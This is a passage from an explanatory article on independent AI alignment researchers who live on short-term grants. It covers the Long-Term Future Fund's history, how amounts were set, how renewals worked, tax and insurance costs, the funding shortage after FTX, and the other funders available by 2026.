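# Independent alignment researchers on short-term grants

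## How a researcher comes to live on six-month grants

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. Much of it happens inside large companies, because training and testing the most capable models requires computing power and access that few outsiders have. Some of it needs far less. A mathematician with a laptop and a notebook can work on a theory of how agents form goals, and a programmer can run experiments on small models that anyone can download. The largest cost of such work is often the researcher's rent and food.

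An independent researcher does research full time, or nearly so, without being employed by a university, company or research institute. Many independent alignment researchers live on short-term grants, which pay one person's living and research costs for a fixed period, usually six to twelve months, with no promise of renewal. The stipend is the part of the grant that covers living costs, as distinct from money for computing, travel or office space.

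### Where the small grants came from

For years the main source of these grants was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund that closed in 2026. It did not start out as a fund for individuals. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports a movement of people trying to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, set it up in 2017 as one of four funds. CEA's *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017) describes them as a service for donors who wanted an expert to pick charities for them. The expert for the long-run future was Nick Beckstead, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025. By mid-December 2017 his fund had made one grant. *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* criticized this pace the following summer.

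Beckstead stepped down in 2018. He had meant to support good projects that his employer, Open Philanthropy, could not. In a statement published by CEA (2018), he said he had found fewer of them than he expected, partly because Open Philanthropy's spending in the area had grown so quickly. A committee of five replaced him that autumn. CEA's *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* sets out the committee's plan for three rounds of grants a year. More than 50 smaller projects applied to the first round. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018), the money went to two events, a forecasting community and two established organisations.

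Stipends for people working alone began with the next round. An early call for applications, the Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund application is closing this Friday*, invited people to request funding for a few months of study in a new field or a year to test an idea. An unexpected donation of about $715,000 led the managers to reopen applications for two weeks. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 recipients, at least five of them individuals who received between $20,000 and $30,000 for their own research.

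Demand for these grants was strong because jobs were scarce. At a public Q&A with the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund in December 2020, Linda Linsefors, who was trying to build support for independent researchers, argued that safety organisations had too few openings for everyone able to do the work, so a rejection was weak evidence about a candidate's ability. Two managers agreed. One, Adam Gleave, had seen universities reject doctoral applicants who he was sure would have received offers a few years earlier. He was happy to fund people who were nearly ready to be hired by an organisation. But he did not want a large share of the field to work alone for long, because organisations provide structure and mentors, and he thought solo work prepared people poorly for a conventional career. Linsefors replied that the founders of the existing safety organisations had managed without mentors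 in the field. This was true of the founders who succeeded, but it doesn't show how the average grantee does.

### One grant, from application to renewal

The two grants Tegan McCaslin received in 2019 illustrate most of the cycle. She worked on AI forecasting and strategy, which is closely related to alignment research, and had recently left AI Impacts, a small research group. She proposed to research her own list of questions while looking for more senior people to work with.

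*Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*, by a guest manager of a sister fund, estimates that writing an application takes under two hours once the applicant has a plan. Some successful applicants took ten minutes. The post also recommends applying to several funders at once and telling each about the others.

Someone then has to judge the plan. At the ARM Fund, another sister fund, one assessor studies the application, writes up its benefits and drawbacks, and scores it from −5 to +5, according to the fund's *Our grantmaking process*. Other managers read the assessment and add their own scores, and the application passes if the average clears a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. References can matter a lot, because even specialists find alignment research hard to judge. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020), fund manager Oliver Habryka recommended $100,000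 for the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy while admitting that he did not fully understand her research agenda. He relied mainly on what other researchers told him.

Habryka's published reasons for McCaslin's grant concern her position more than her research questions. People in the field already knew and trusted her, and he thought it important to give good researchers runway, the number of months a person can keep working before the money runs out. Low salaries had left many people with little runway. He argued in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 report that if a job did not work out, they had to chase short-term income just when they should have been learning and trying out other places to work.

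CEA was legally responsible for the money, so it had to approve each payment even after the managers had recommended a grant. In the same round, the managers recommended $20,000 for Lauren Lee, who wanted to help people in the field avoid burnout. Her request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. She revised it and the managers recommended it again, but CEA declined it as outside the fund's scope. A private donor eventually paid. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF*, from 2026, still lists grants to individuals among the kinds that could be legally complex and take up a disproportionate amount of time.

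In 2021 EA Funds, the CEA project that housed the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), dropped fixed application rounds and aimed to evaluate most applications within 21 days. In 2025 the LTFF tried fixed rounds again. It set a deadline of 15 February, promised answers by 31 March and expected to pay out most of the money by 30 April. On that timetable, a researcher with a six-month grant had to apply again in the fourth month to avoid a gap in funding, with little more than three months of results to show.

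Once a grant is approved, the researcher receives a grant agreement. Some agreements hold the researcher closely to the plan, while others fund whatever work he or she thinks best. The legal relationship also varies. In *Grantees*, Wagner (2022) asked people who lived on such grants how they managed, and received replies on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. Gavin Taylor, an LTFF grantee in Brazil, had shown his agreement to a tax lawyer, who concluded that Taylor had to spend the money on the research but owed the funder no services in return. Ben Williamson, whose grants came from a sister fund, said his agreements listed him as an independent contractor. Neither man had an employer. The money can also arrive unevenly. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher in the United States, once received 26 months' pay in one calendar year.

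When the grant ends, the researcher reports on how they spent the money. The managers said in 2020 that they examined past work in detail if the person applied again, and that the bar for renewals tended to be higher than for first grants. This is because the fund knowingly backed projects that were unlikely to succeed, and it had no reason to fund one again after it had clearly failed. McCaslin met the higher bar and received a further $40,000 in November 2019, after she had sent the fund early drafts and researchers she had worked with had given good reports of her (Habryka, 2019).

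Grantees disagree about how well a first grant predicts another. Byrnes told Wagner that getting a grant one year is strong evidence of getting one the next, since the researcher now has more experience and better connections. His own renewals had come through well before the old money ran out, though he pointed out that this was a sample of one. Another commenter, Linch, thought the argument too optimistic for beginners. He argued that a funder may sensibly fund a newcomer who has only a 20 per cent chance of turning out to be outstanding, but that the newcomer should not plan as if the grant were a normal job. Linch had no figures on renewals, but his reasoning fits the managers' account of how they chose.

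### The costs of having no employer

Grantees have to arrange much of what a payroll department would otherwise handle, starting with tax. Many countries treat a grant as self-employment income if it is the person's main income, and EA Funds' *Can I get tax advice from EV relating to my grant?* makes the grantee responsible for declaring it and paying the tax. Wise (2022), in *Things for grant applicants to remember about living expenses*, warns that the bill will probably be much higher than an employee's, because self-employed people pay both the employer's and the employee's contributions.

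Tax rules for grants differ from country to country. Respondents to Wagner reported that Brazil exempts research grants that count as donations, and that Sweden does the same if the money comes as a lump sum. Australia exempts scholarships only for full-time students, so Jay Bailey, who was using his grant to study on his own, owed tax on it.

In the United States, the next large expense is health insurance. Several respondents bought theirs on the public insurance marketplace, and they paid into individual retirement accounts in place of a company pension. Wise adds short-term disability insurance, which replaces income for roughly one to six months after an illness, an operation or a birth. Most of these policies cover a pregnancy only if it began after the policy did, and many don't cover pregnancy at all for the first nine or twelve months. A researcher on a six-month grant may therefore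 have to buy a policy well before knowing whether there will be a second grant. One respondent guessed that a salary of $50,000 costs an American employer $75,000 or more once taxes and benefits are included. Whatever the exact figure, a grant has to be a good deal larger than a salary to leave the researcher equally well off.

Many countries tie work visas to a sponsoring employer, and a grant does not provide one. A researcher who wants to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the field is, may need another legal route.

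### Five questions about precarity

Whether living on short-term grants is precarious, and more precarious than the alternatives, depends on what one compares. The same five questions apply to a grant, a doctorate, a postdoctoral contract or a job at a young charity.

1. How long is the income guaranteed? For a typical grant the answer is six to twelve months, though the LTFF also agreed in 2020 to support Richard Ngo through a three-year doctorate. The period can be shorter too. In 2025 a reader of the Long-Term Future Fund's announcement quoted an application page that ruled out any grant running past 31 August of that year.

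2. How many independent payers are there? Two funds are independent if a refusal or a bad year at one says little about the other, and counting names can mislead. When the LTFF closed, some of its managers planned to go on making grants through both the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and a new programme called Lightcone Commons, and the first of these also puts money into the second.

3. Who bridges a gap between the end of one grant and the start of the next? An American employee who loses a job can usually claim unemployment insurance, and a self-employed grantee normally cannot. That leaves savings, a partner's income or other paid work. Byrnes limited the danger at the start by keeping his old job until his first one-year grant was final.

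4. What benefits and legal protection apply? This covers health insurance, sick pay, parental leave and pension contributions, as well as notice periods and protection against dismissal. A grantee can buy some of these. Nobody sells a notice period.

5. What remains when the money stops? A former employee of a known institute keeps a line on a CV and colleagues who can vouch for the work. An independent researcher may have only publications, online writing and whatever references he or she has gathered. Linch noted in reply to Wagner that many of these researchers have skills that other employers pay well for, which protects their income but does nothing for the research they leave behind.

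A researcher's personal risk doesn't depend only on how long their funding lasts. A software engineer with two years' savings and a working spouse can live on six-month grants with little risk, while a doctoral student with three years of guaranteed pay may still be in trouble if their supervisor leaves.

### What evidence exists

There is no full census of independent alignment researchers. Fund records come closest, but they count grants rather than people. EA Funds puts the LTFF's lifetime total at more than 820 grants, which includes payments to organisations, events and projects outside AI, and counts people with renewed grants more than once. The public lists are also incomplete. In the fund's report on January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues count 327 grants paid and say that 52 grantees asked to stay out of the public reports. People who live on savings, or on a private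 donor's support as Lee did, may never appear in the records.

The definition is also unclear in some cases. Alex Turner, who received $30,000 in the 2019 round, was a doctoral student with a teaching post and wanted the money so he could spend more time on alignment. Some researchers who set their own agenda are formally employed by a "virtual institute", a body that administers grants for a fee. The number of independent researchers therefore depends on whether these two groups are counted.

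Funders also publish their terms, and occasionally a fund runs short or closes, which makes it possible to look at what happened to the people it paid. A few funders have followed up with the people they supported. Grantees write about their own lives, although those who left the field have less reason to. The best studies of how losing a grant affects a career come from other sciences, where governments keep records on thousands of applicants and researchers can compare those who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it.

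## What fund records and published terms show

The LTFF's fullest record of its small grants covers the sixteen months from January 2022 to April 2023. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *April 2023* that the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, an average of about $37,000. The managers accepted 50.0 per cent of the applications they considered in detail. The rate was 37.4 per cent including desk rejections, the applications they turned down after a first look.

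Those months were unusually busy, accounting for about two-fifths of the fund's 820 or so grants. EA Funds puts the fund's lifetime spending at just under $35 million. Over the next eleven months, when the fund had less money and a higher funding bar (the lowest quality at which it would still make a grant), it paid 141 grants. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) gives acceptance rates of 23.7 per cent excluding desk rejections and 19.3 per cent including them. The public database shows only 20 grants for all of 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform where people post funding proposals in public. Both acceptance rates combine organisations with individuals and new applicants with people seeking renewal, so neither gives the odds for a researcher whose grant is about to end.

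### Lengths and amounts

Bergal and colleagues list most of their 327 grants individually, and 96 of those listed paid for people's time over a stated period. Of these, 8 ran for less than three months, 28 for three to five months, 29 for six months, 6 for seven to nine months, 19 for twelve months, and 6 for longer. Two-thirds lasted six months or less. Only 54 fit the usual description of these grants as six to twelve months long, and most of the rest were shorter. Some recipients worked on biosecurity or AI policy rather than alignment, and many were learning machine learning in the hope of starting research later.

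The median grant to one person was $33,000 for six months and $80,000 for twelve months. Individual grants varied widely. Iván Godoy received $6,000 for six months of full-time study and research in Buenos Aires, while Alexander Turner, by then an established researcher, was awarded $220,000 for a year. Some grants also covered computing or travel, so the stipend was smaller than the grant. Others paid for part-time work.

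One larger database, *Trace*, which Manifund introduced in *Announcing Trace*, tracks more than 4,500 AI safety grants worth $2.8 billion. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the subject labels, and that the totals for funders that don't report their donations are guesses. The database is good enough to show roughly where the field's money goes, but much less useful for working out how long a grant kept one person at work.

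### Seventy per cent of an industry salary

Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, explains in an appendix to the 2023 report how managers set grant amounts. They estimated what similar work in industry would pay where the applicant planned to live, then compared the request with roughly 70 per cent of that figure. If the two were close, they granted the request. If not, they might adjust it, though they were more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one.

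Habryka used the same rule, explaining that he wanted stipends high enough to keep good people from leaving for industry and low enough to deter people who applied because grants came with little supervision. He also thought self-employed people should receive 20 to 40 per cent more than employees, to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration.

The size of a grant depends heavily on whether managers applied both rules or only the first. For someone who could earn $150,000 in industry, 70% of that salary is $105,000. Adding Habryka's allowance raises the grant to between $126,000 and $147,000, close to the industry salary. Without the allowance, $105,000 is worth about as much to the researcher as an employee's salary of $75,000 to $87,500. Parikh's description of the procedure doesn't mention the allowance.

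Actual stipends seem to have been lower than the rule suggests, at least for people with good prospects elsewhere. In *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, a fundraising post from late 2024, one of the managers put the typical stipend at about $100,000 a year and thought many recipients could earn $200,000 to $500,000 or more in software engineering. For them, the typical stipend was at most half of industry pay. Modest requests may explain part of the difference. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked for $71,000, which Zhang and colleagues thought was substantially less than he could have earned elsewhere. Under Parikh's procedure, a manager was unlikely to offer more than an applicant requested.

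### The wait for a decision

The fund's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. Bergal (2023), in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, adds that the mean across all time was 54 days, but warns that the mean is unstable. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap between them is consistent with her account that the fund had taken a very long time over a small number of applications.

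Bergal blamed the way the fund worked. Most managers had other jobs and spent three to ten hours a week on the fund. It received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023. By then people could apply at any time, so each application had its own deadline. Only one manager reviewed most applications, so Bergal had to give the second opinion herself, and applications piled up waiting for her.

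*Lies and disrespect from the EA Infrastructure Fund*, a complaint about the LTFF's sister fund, drew several replies from people with similar stories. One had waited four months for the LTFF, with no answer to emails, and knew a couple of others with the same trouble. Another, who got a grant after long delays, found the experience stressful but attributed it to overworked staff in a difficult legal situation. People with a grievance are more likely to reply to a post like this, so the thread can't show how common such waits were.

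A member of EA Funds' staff answered with figures for all its funds. Among people who had applied in the last 90 days, the median wait was 20 days and the mean was 25. These figures could not include a four-month wait, because nobody in that group could have waited longer than 90 days. A commenter noticed the problem and suggested publishing far more informative figures, namely several percentiles and the share still without an answer, using only applications at least three months old.

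Even an accurate median wait time has limited value to someone who is still waiting. *Uncommon career advice* points out that an applicant who has waited five days longer than the median doesn't know whether the application is late or whether it is reasonable to write and ask.

To avoid a gap in funding, a researcher on a six-month grant has to reapply about a month before the money runs out if the wait is 29 days, or after only two months if the wait is four months.

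Waits in late 2026 still vary a lot between funders. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began large-scale grantmaking that year, takes an average of 12 days to decide on its grants for people moving into AI safety, according to Manifund. The Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched to replace the LTFF, says it responds in six to eight weeks but warns of longer delays on its application form.

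### Few funders make small grants

*A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, written by a fund manager, argued that most large funders in the field had minimum grant sizes in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. If so, a researcher who needs $50,000 for six months would have very few places to apply, however much money the field had overall. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, a 2026 launch post for a public funding database, makes the same argument about independent researchers and established funders.

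The practical reason large funders make few small grants is staff time. Manifund counts 232 AI safety grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025, worth $409 million, an average of about $1.8 million. Coefficient would have had to make more than 8,000 grants of $50,000 to give away the same sum. EA Funds likewise says that at large funders' scale, it is rarely practical to assess small grants or reply within weeks.

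The people making this argument were raising money for small grants or launching a service for them, so they stood to gain from it. But Manifund's list of funders supports much of what they said. Astralis, a foundation that hoped to direct about $100 million in 2026, accepts no unsolicited requests. Macroscopic, another large funder, makes grants of $100,000 or more and doesn't reply to most proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a software entrepreneur, and Dustin Moskovitz, recommended 115 grants to 114 organisations in its main 2026 round.

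By 2026, it was no longer true that only one fund would consider individuals. Coefficient's listed grants go down to $12,000, and until September 2026 it ran a programme for people changing careers, which BlueDot has since taken over. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* also notes that several other grantmakers had set up programmes for large numbers of grants since 2017. However, the lack of a minimum grant size doesn't mean that a funder is open to all individual applicants.

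By November 2026 an individual could apply to several places:

- BlueDot offers career transition grants of up to $200,000, generally starting at $20,000, and smaller grants for particular projects.
- The Transformative AI Fund usually gives between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*.
- Lightcone Commons, through which several donors choose grants together, accepts applications all year.
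- Manifund lets anyone post a proposal, though nobody has to fund it.
- The GTR AI Safety Fund, started by a German investor, supports people at any career stage.

Some of these funders draw on the same donors. Moskovitz is one of the two main donors behind Coefficient, which gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years. He also put money into Lightcone Commons and provided almost half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. If he changed his mind about AI safety, a researcher who had applied to three funders might find all three short of money at once. The German fund looks more independent.

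BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, but they averaged about $7,200, less than a month's pay at the LTFF's typical rate, so the large number of grants does not mean many full-time stipends. Its larger career grants are for people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, which suits a newcomer better than someone who has already spent three years on grants.

### The arithmetic of renewal

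How long someone can stay in the field depends more on renewals than on any single grant. No fund is known to publish its renewal rate, but a reader can still estimate how long researchers could stay at different assumed rates.

Suppose each grant lasts L months, and each time one ends the researcher has the same probability p of getting another. The first grant provides L months, the second adds L months with probability p, the third with probability p², and so on. The expected funded time is therefore L + pL + p²L + … = L/(1 − p) months.

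| Length of each grant | Assumed chance of renewal | Expected funded time | Chance of at least two years' funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 12 months | 12.5% |
| 6 months | 80% | 30 months | 51% |
| 12 months | 80% | 60 months | 80% |

The last column uses the same assumptions. A researcher on six-month grants needs three renewals in a row to last two years. With an 80 per cent chance of each renewal, the chance of lasting two years is about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and the chance of stopping after the first six months is 20 per cent.

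The table uses the same 80 per cent chance of renewal for both grant lengths, which is why moving from six-month to twelve-month grants doubles the expected time. A researcher who faces two decisions a year at 80 per cent has a 64 per cent chance of being renewed both times. If the chance at a single yearly decision were also 64 per cent, twelve-month grants would give about 33 months on average, barely more than the 30 months from six-month grants. Longer grants would still mean fewer applications and give the researcher more to show in each one, but they would extend a career by much only if they also improved the yearly odds of renewal.

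The formula leaves out funding gaps and treats the first refusal as the end, though a researcher may come back with a better plan or go to another funder. Researchers also differ in their chances of renewal. If half of a group had a 90 per cent chance each time and the other half 50 per cent, the average funded time on six-month grants would be 36 months, but the second half would average only a year. A fund could therefore report a respectable average even if many of its grantees lost funding quickly.

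Public records show that some grantees receive long runs of grants. Zhang and colleagues say that the fund had supported Logan Smith for two years with $40,000 every six months. If each renewal had a 50 per cent chance, only one grantee in eight would get that far. Maximilian Kaufmann received $7,000 in April 2022, then $20,000 for four months that November and $45,000 for nine months the following March. Counting names that appear twice is not a reliable way to estimate the chance of renewal, because someone who appears only once may have been refused a renewal, but may also have found a job, won money elsewhere or never applied again. Many entries are also anonymous.

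### Is a solo grant the most precarious arrangement?

Fellowships are the obvious comparison because they attract many of the same people. A fellowship selects a cohort for a fixed-length programme and gives its members pay, mentors and usually a workplace. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists the current terms. MATS, in Berkeley and London, lasts 12 weeks and pays $1,250 a week. ERA, in Cambridge, lasts 10 weeks. LASR Labs, in London, lasts 13 weeks and pays £15,000. Astra, in Berkeley, lasts five months and pays $8,400 a month.

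A job at a small nonprofit can also depend on a short grant. BlueDot's Seed Grants for new projects and organisations provide $20,000 to $200,000 over six to twelve months. Two salaries of $100,000 would use up the largest grant within a year. The table below applies the five questions about precarity to each arrangement. The entries for postdoctoral posts and company jobs give the usual form of employment, but individual contracts vary.

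| Question | Solo grant | Fellowship | Postdoctoral post | Small donor-funded nonprofit | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long is the income guaranteed? | Mostly 3–12 months | About 10 weeks to 5 months | Usually 1–3 years | Depends on reserves; a seed grant may last 6–12 months | No end date, but often no guaranteed term either |
| How many independent payers? | Often one at a time; can combine funders | One programme | One university, often using one research grant | One employer, often with few donors | One employer, with customers and investors |
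| Who bridges a gap? | Savings, family or other work | Much the same, unless the programme grants an extension | Often unemployment insurance | Often unemployment insurance | Often unemployment insurance, plus savings from higher pay |
| What benefits and protection? | Only what the researcher buys | Varies; some provide housing, meals or visa help | Usually employee benefits | Employee benefits, as far as the budget allows | Usually the fullest benefits |
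| What remains afterwards? | Publications, online writing, references | A project, a mentor and a cohort | Publications and a university's name | Colleagues and a line on a CV | A well-known employer and colleagues |

The typical solo grant lasts six months, longer than any of the four fellowships guarantees, so solo grants are not the most precarious option in terms of guaranteed time. MATS pays at almost the same yearly rate, about $65,000 compared with $66,000 for the median six-month grant. Fellows often also get housing or meals. MATS offers an optional extension of six to twelve months, but researchers can't count on getting one when they start.

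Company jobs are harder to judge on this question. Employers in most of the United States can dismiss someone without notice, so an engineer at an AI company may have less guaranteed income than a grantee who has already received six months of funding. In practice, though, the engineer expects the salary to continue past those six months, when the grantee's funding is due to end.

The number of payers also casts doubt on the claim. Employees usually have one, while an independent researcher can combine two, as Vanessa Kosoy did when the LTFF paid half of her stipend for two years and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, paid the other half. But most grantees probably have one payer at a time, and the overlap between donors makes a second application less of a safeguard than it seems.

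The argument that solo grants are precarious is much stronger on gaps and benefits, because postdoctoral researchers and nonprofit employees usually have at least some of the protections that a grantee must buy or go without. Parikh acknowledged in 2023 that the LTFF provided no health insurance or office, and that its stipends often gave less financial security than full-time employment. A fellow who receives a stipend without being employed may be just as exposed, but for a shorter time.

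A strong solo project can lead to a job, but a fellowship provides a mentor who has watched the work and can vouch for it. This helps someone without a track record, though an established researcher with well-known publications may not need it.

Researchers can also avoid these terms and keep most of the freedom of independent research by taking a position closer to employment. The MATS Residency, which cleverhack lists separately from the 12-week programme, pays researchers $155,000 to $285,000 a year with benefits to pursue their own agendas for 6 to 24 months. It takes up to 30 people a year, and they must spend at least a third of their time at a MATS office.

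Early-career researchers often complete a fellowship and then apply for a solo grant. In late 2024 an LTFF manager reported that more than two-thirds of a typical MATS cohort applied to the fund for money to continue. These applicants had already passed a demanding selection; cleverhack cites acceptance rates of around 3 to 10 per cent for selective full-time programmes. A researcher who then won a six-month grant would have won two competitions for about nine months of income.

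## What happened to individual grants when funding changed

The renewal table uses a fixed chance of getting another grant, but the real chance depends on how much money a fund has and whether anyone still wants to run it. After November 2022, money ran short while the LTFF stayed open. In 2026, the LTFF closed while the field's total funding was growing. These episodes can serve as natural experiments, because events outside the researchers' control changed their circumstances and allow a comparison of before and after. The comparisons are imperfect because nobody tracked a group of similar researchers whose funding stayed the same, and the number of applicants was also changing.

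### The shortage after FTX

FTX, a large cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. Its founders' wealth had paid for the FTX Future Fund, which began making grants that February and soon became one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. The Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) raised the average score an application needed from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022, on a scale from −5 to +5. By August 2023 the bar had reached 2.9, according to the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, published that month. The first rise followed an estimate of funding gaps across the whole field by Asya Bergal, then the fund's chair. The second came when the LTFF was nearly out of cash. It had $992,870 in reserve on 3 July 2023 and had spent about $1 million a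 month that spring.

Bergal and colleagues calculated that the November bar, which was half a point higher, would have ruled out 28 per cent of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022, assuming the managers' scores meant the same thing all year. In summer 2023 the managers also put on hold roughly the bottom 40 per cent of the grants that cleared the bar. If both cuts had applied to 100 grants from early 2022, 72 would have survived the first and about 43 would have survived both.

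Applicants didn't always know they were on hold, and without a refusal they might not realise they should look for other work. One commenter on the fund's report had just spoken to an applicant who had never heard of the policy and now suspected it explained the silence. Another person had applied at the end of April and emailed twice over four months without an answer, until a staff member apologised and sent an explanation.

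According to its payment records, the LTFF paid about 20 grants a month from January 2022 to April 2023 and about 13 a month over the next eleven months, a fall of more than a third. Its acceptance rate fell by about half because applications were also increasing, from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. Some of the new applicants had probably lost FTX money, but monthly applications had already doubled before FTX failed. The fund's managers thought the applications were unusually good, which is evidence against the acceptance rate having fallen because applicants were weaker, although the managers were asking for donations when they wrote this.

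### A gap of $4.1 million

Open Philanthropy supplied 40 or 45 per cent of the LTFF's money in 2022 (the fund's posts give both figures). In summer 2023, Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with an offer to add $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million over six months. EA Funds presented this as a step towards independence. Open Philanthropy had been paying for all of EA Funds' operations, and Bergal was on its staff while she chaired the LTFF. Claire Zabel, who ran the relevant programme at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the match would give the fund time to find other supporters.

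At the end of August two managers published an appeal under their forum names, Linch (Linchuan Zhang) and calebp (Caleb Parikh). Linch and calebp (2023), in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, calculated the LTFF's gap for the next six months as follows:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants at $1 million a month | $6.0 million |
| Share of EA Funds' running costs | $0.2 million |
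| Less donations expected without an appeal | −$0.7 million |
| Less Open Philanthropy's match on those donations | −$1.4 million |
| Shortfall | $4.1 million |

Donors needed to find about half of the shortfall, rather than the third that a 2:1 match would suggest, because the match had a limit. The expected donations would use $1.4 million of it, leaving $2.1 million to match the next $1.05 million. Donors would have to supply the last $950,000 or so unmatched, for a total of about $2 million. A few weeks earlier, EA Funds had asked for only $1.27 million in extra donations. Its estimate of the gap was a little smaller, at $3.84 million, mainly because it left out running costs. But it also assumed that every dollar would be matched, which would have required almost $4 million from Open Philanthropy, more than the limit allowed.

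By 13 September the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million in cash and firm promises, worth $3.3 million with the match. That is four-fifths of the shortfall if all of it came on top of the donations the managers already expected. If the $1.1 million includes those donations, it is fairer to compare the $3.3 million with the whole $6.2 million budget, of which it covers just over half. Zhang thought the fund was no longer very short of money for the six months in question, though it could still make good grants with more. Donors had used up the match by 21 December.

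The worst of the LTFF's cash shortage therefore lasted perhaps two or three months, which was still a long time for someone whose stipend ended in July.

The match also made the fund's income less steady. While donations are below the matching limit, each dollar lost in donations costs the fund three dollars under a 2:1 match, compared with one under a fixed grant. Linch and calebp attribute part of the fall in donations to poor returns on technology shares and cryptocurrency, so a bad year in those markets would now reduce the money from Open Philanthropy as well.

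The LTFF had little in reserve when donations fell because it didn't save from one year to the next. Its policy was to even out spending over a few months, and to lower the bar for grants after a windfall and raise it after a bad year. The managers chose this policy because they didn't consider themselves experts on when the field would need money most, couldn't take as much risk investing the balance as a rich donor could, and had heard complaints from donors when money sat unspent. Applicants therefore absorbed most of the change in donations, and those who applied in summer 2023 faced a higher bar than people with the same plan a year and a half earlier.

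Some new money arrived in 2023. *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, from Oliver Habryka's organisation Lightcone Infrastructure, invited applications until early July, on a form meant to take an hour or two. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) reported $21.29 million in awards for the second half of that year, including $9.62 million through Lightspeed Grants. The Lightspeed money was more than twice the LTFF's shortfall, but organisations could apply for it as well as individuals. Most of it came from Jaan Tallinn, who was already one of the field's main donors.

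### Which individuals lose funding first

Zhang and Parikh wanted to show donors what their money would fund, so they ranked the previous six months of applications by score and worked out how far down the list each budget would reach. They then picked applications at random from each band and combined them into fictional examples. The table shows some of the examples of grants to individuals, starting with those that would lose funding first if the budget shrank.

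| Six-month budget needed | Score threshold | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Lower than the fund had ever used | Junior software engineer continuing alignment research at a well-known institution: six months, $40,000 |
| $7.5 million | 2.0, the bar before November 2022 | Computer science PhD graduate changing research area after an earlier grant without substantial results: one year, $85,000 |
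| $5 million | 2.5, the bar until July 2023 | Recent master's graduate working with a senior researcher: nine months, $75,000 |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | Machine learning PhD with a new approach to interpretability, the study of how models work inside: one year, $120,000. Physics doctoral student moving into AI safety: four months, $7,500 |
| $100,000 | Higher still | Highly recommended theoretical computer science PhD in a cheap area: one year, $55,000 |

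Individuals appear at every level, so a shortage didn't push them out as a group. Beginners were the most exposed. Zhang described a common kind of applicant, a final-year student or recent graduate of a leading university who wants six to twelve months to explore a project. A mentor may be excited about the idea, but the fund's managers are not. The applicant shows interest and above-average ability, but nothing exceptional. Zhang thought the median application of this kind fell just above the bar used before November 2022 and a bit below the one that followed.

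A doctorate did not guarantee continued funding either. The PhD graduate with a disappointing first grant drops out before the master's graduate who has a senior collaborator. This fits the managers' account that weak results from a first grant count against its renewal.

Cost also mattered. One manager, answering questions about the 2023 report, described comparing each application with a "breakeven" grant, one only just worth making. If a proposal cost three times as much, the manager asked whether it would do more good than three breakeven grants. By this reasoning, a researcher who lives cheaply can still be funded after a budget cut when an equally able one in San Francisco is not. This may partly explain why a $7,500 grant for a career change stays in the table at a budget of $1 million.

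The order of the examples is only approximate, because the managers scored carefully near the threshold and loosely elsewhere, where the decision was obvious. The examples are also composites, so nobody can look up what the rejected applicants did next.

The August 2023 appeal suggests that the shortage also affected stronger applicants. Habryka wrote that many participants in MATS, the research fellowship, had applied for money to continue work they had started there. He rated these applications above the usual standard and thought a substantial number of urgent opportunities would probably go unfunded. Lawrence Chan, a researcher who assessed a batch of AI safety applications for the fund, wanted to support a third to a half of them, but Zhang and Parikh said the fund was on track to support a much lower share. Habryka and Chan were helping to raise money, but they were also describing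 specific applications they had read.

A year later, applicants near the funding bar looked more experienced. In November 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published fictionalised versions of applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected. One was for a six-month stipend of $60,000 for an independent researcher studying deception in language models, who had already published at major machine learning venues. Another was for $6,000 to fund weekend work by someone with a full-time job in industry and a record of published research. A commenter complained that the list doesn't reveal which applications succeeded. The examples could mean that the bar had risen beyond promising graduates, but also that more applicants in the field had publications.

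A fund can also save money by making smaller grants. A volunteer organiser replying to EA Funds suggested that the managers offer applicants a third of their budget instead of refusing them, since something was better than nothing. Parikh answered that they already adjusted budgets, but worried that people would feel unable to turn down deals they didn't want. The suggestion suits an event or a website better than a stipend, because a third of six months' living costs lasts a researcher only two months before they have to look for money again. In the 2023 report, Habryka was undecided about whether the fund should lower stipends in general, accepting the loss of some talented people to cope better with future shocks.

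### Demands for money already paid

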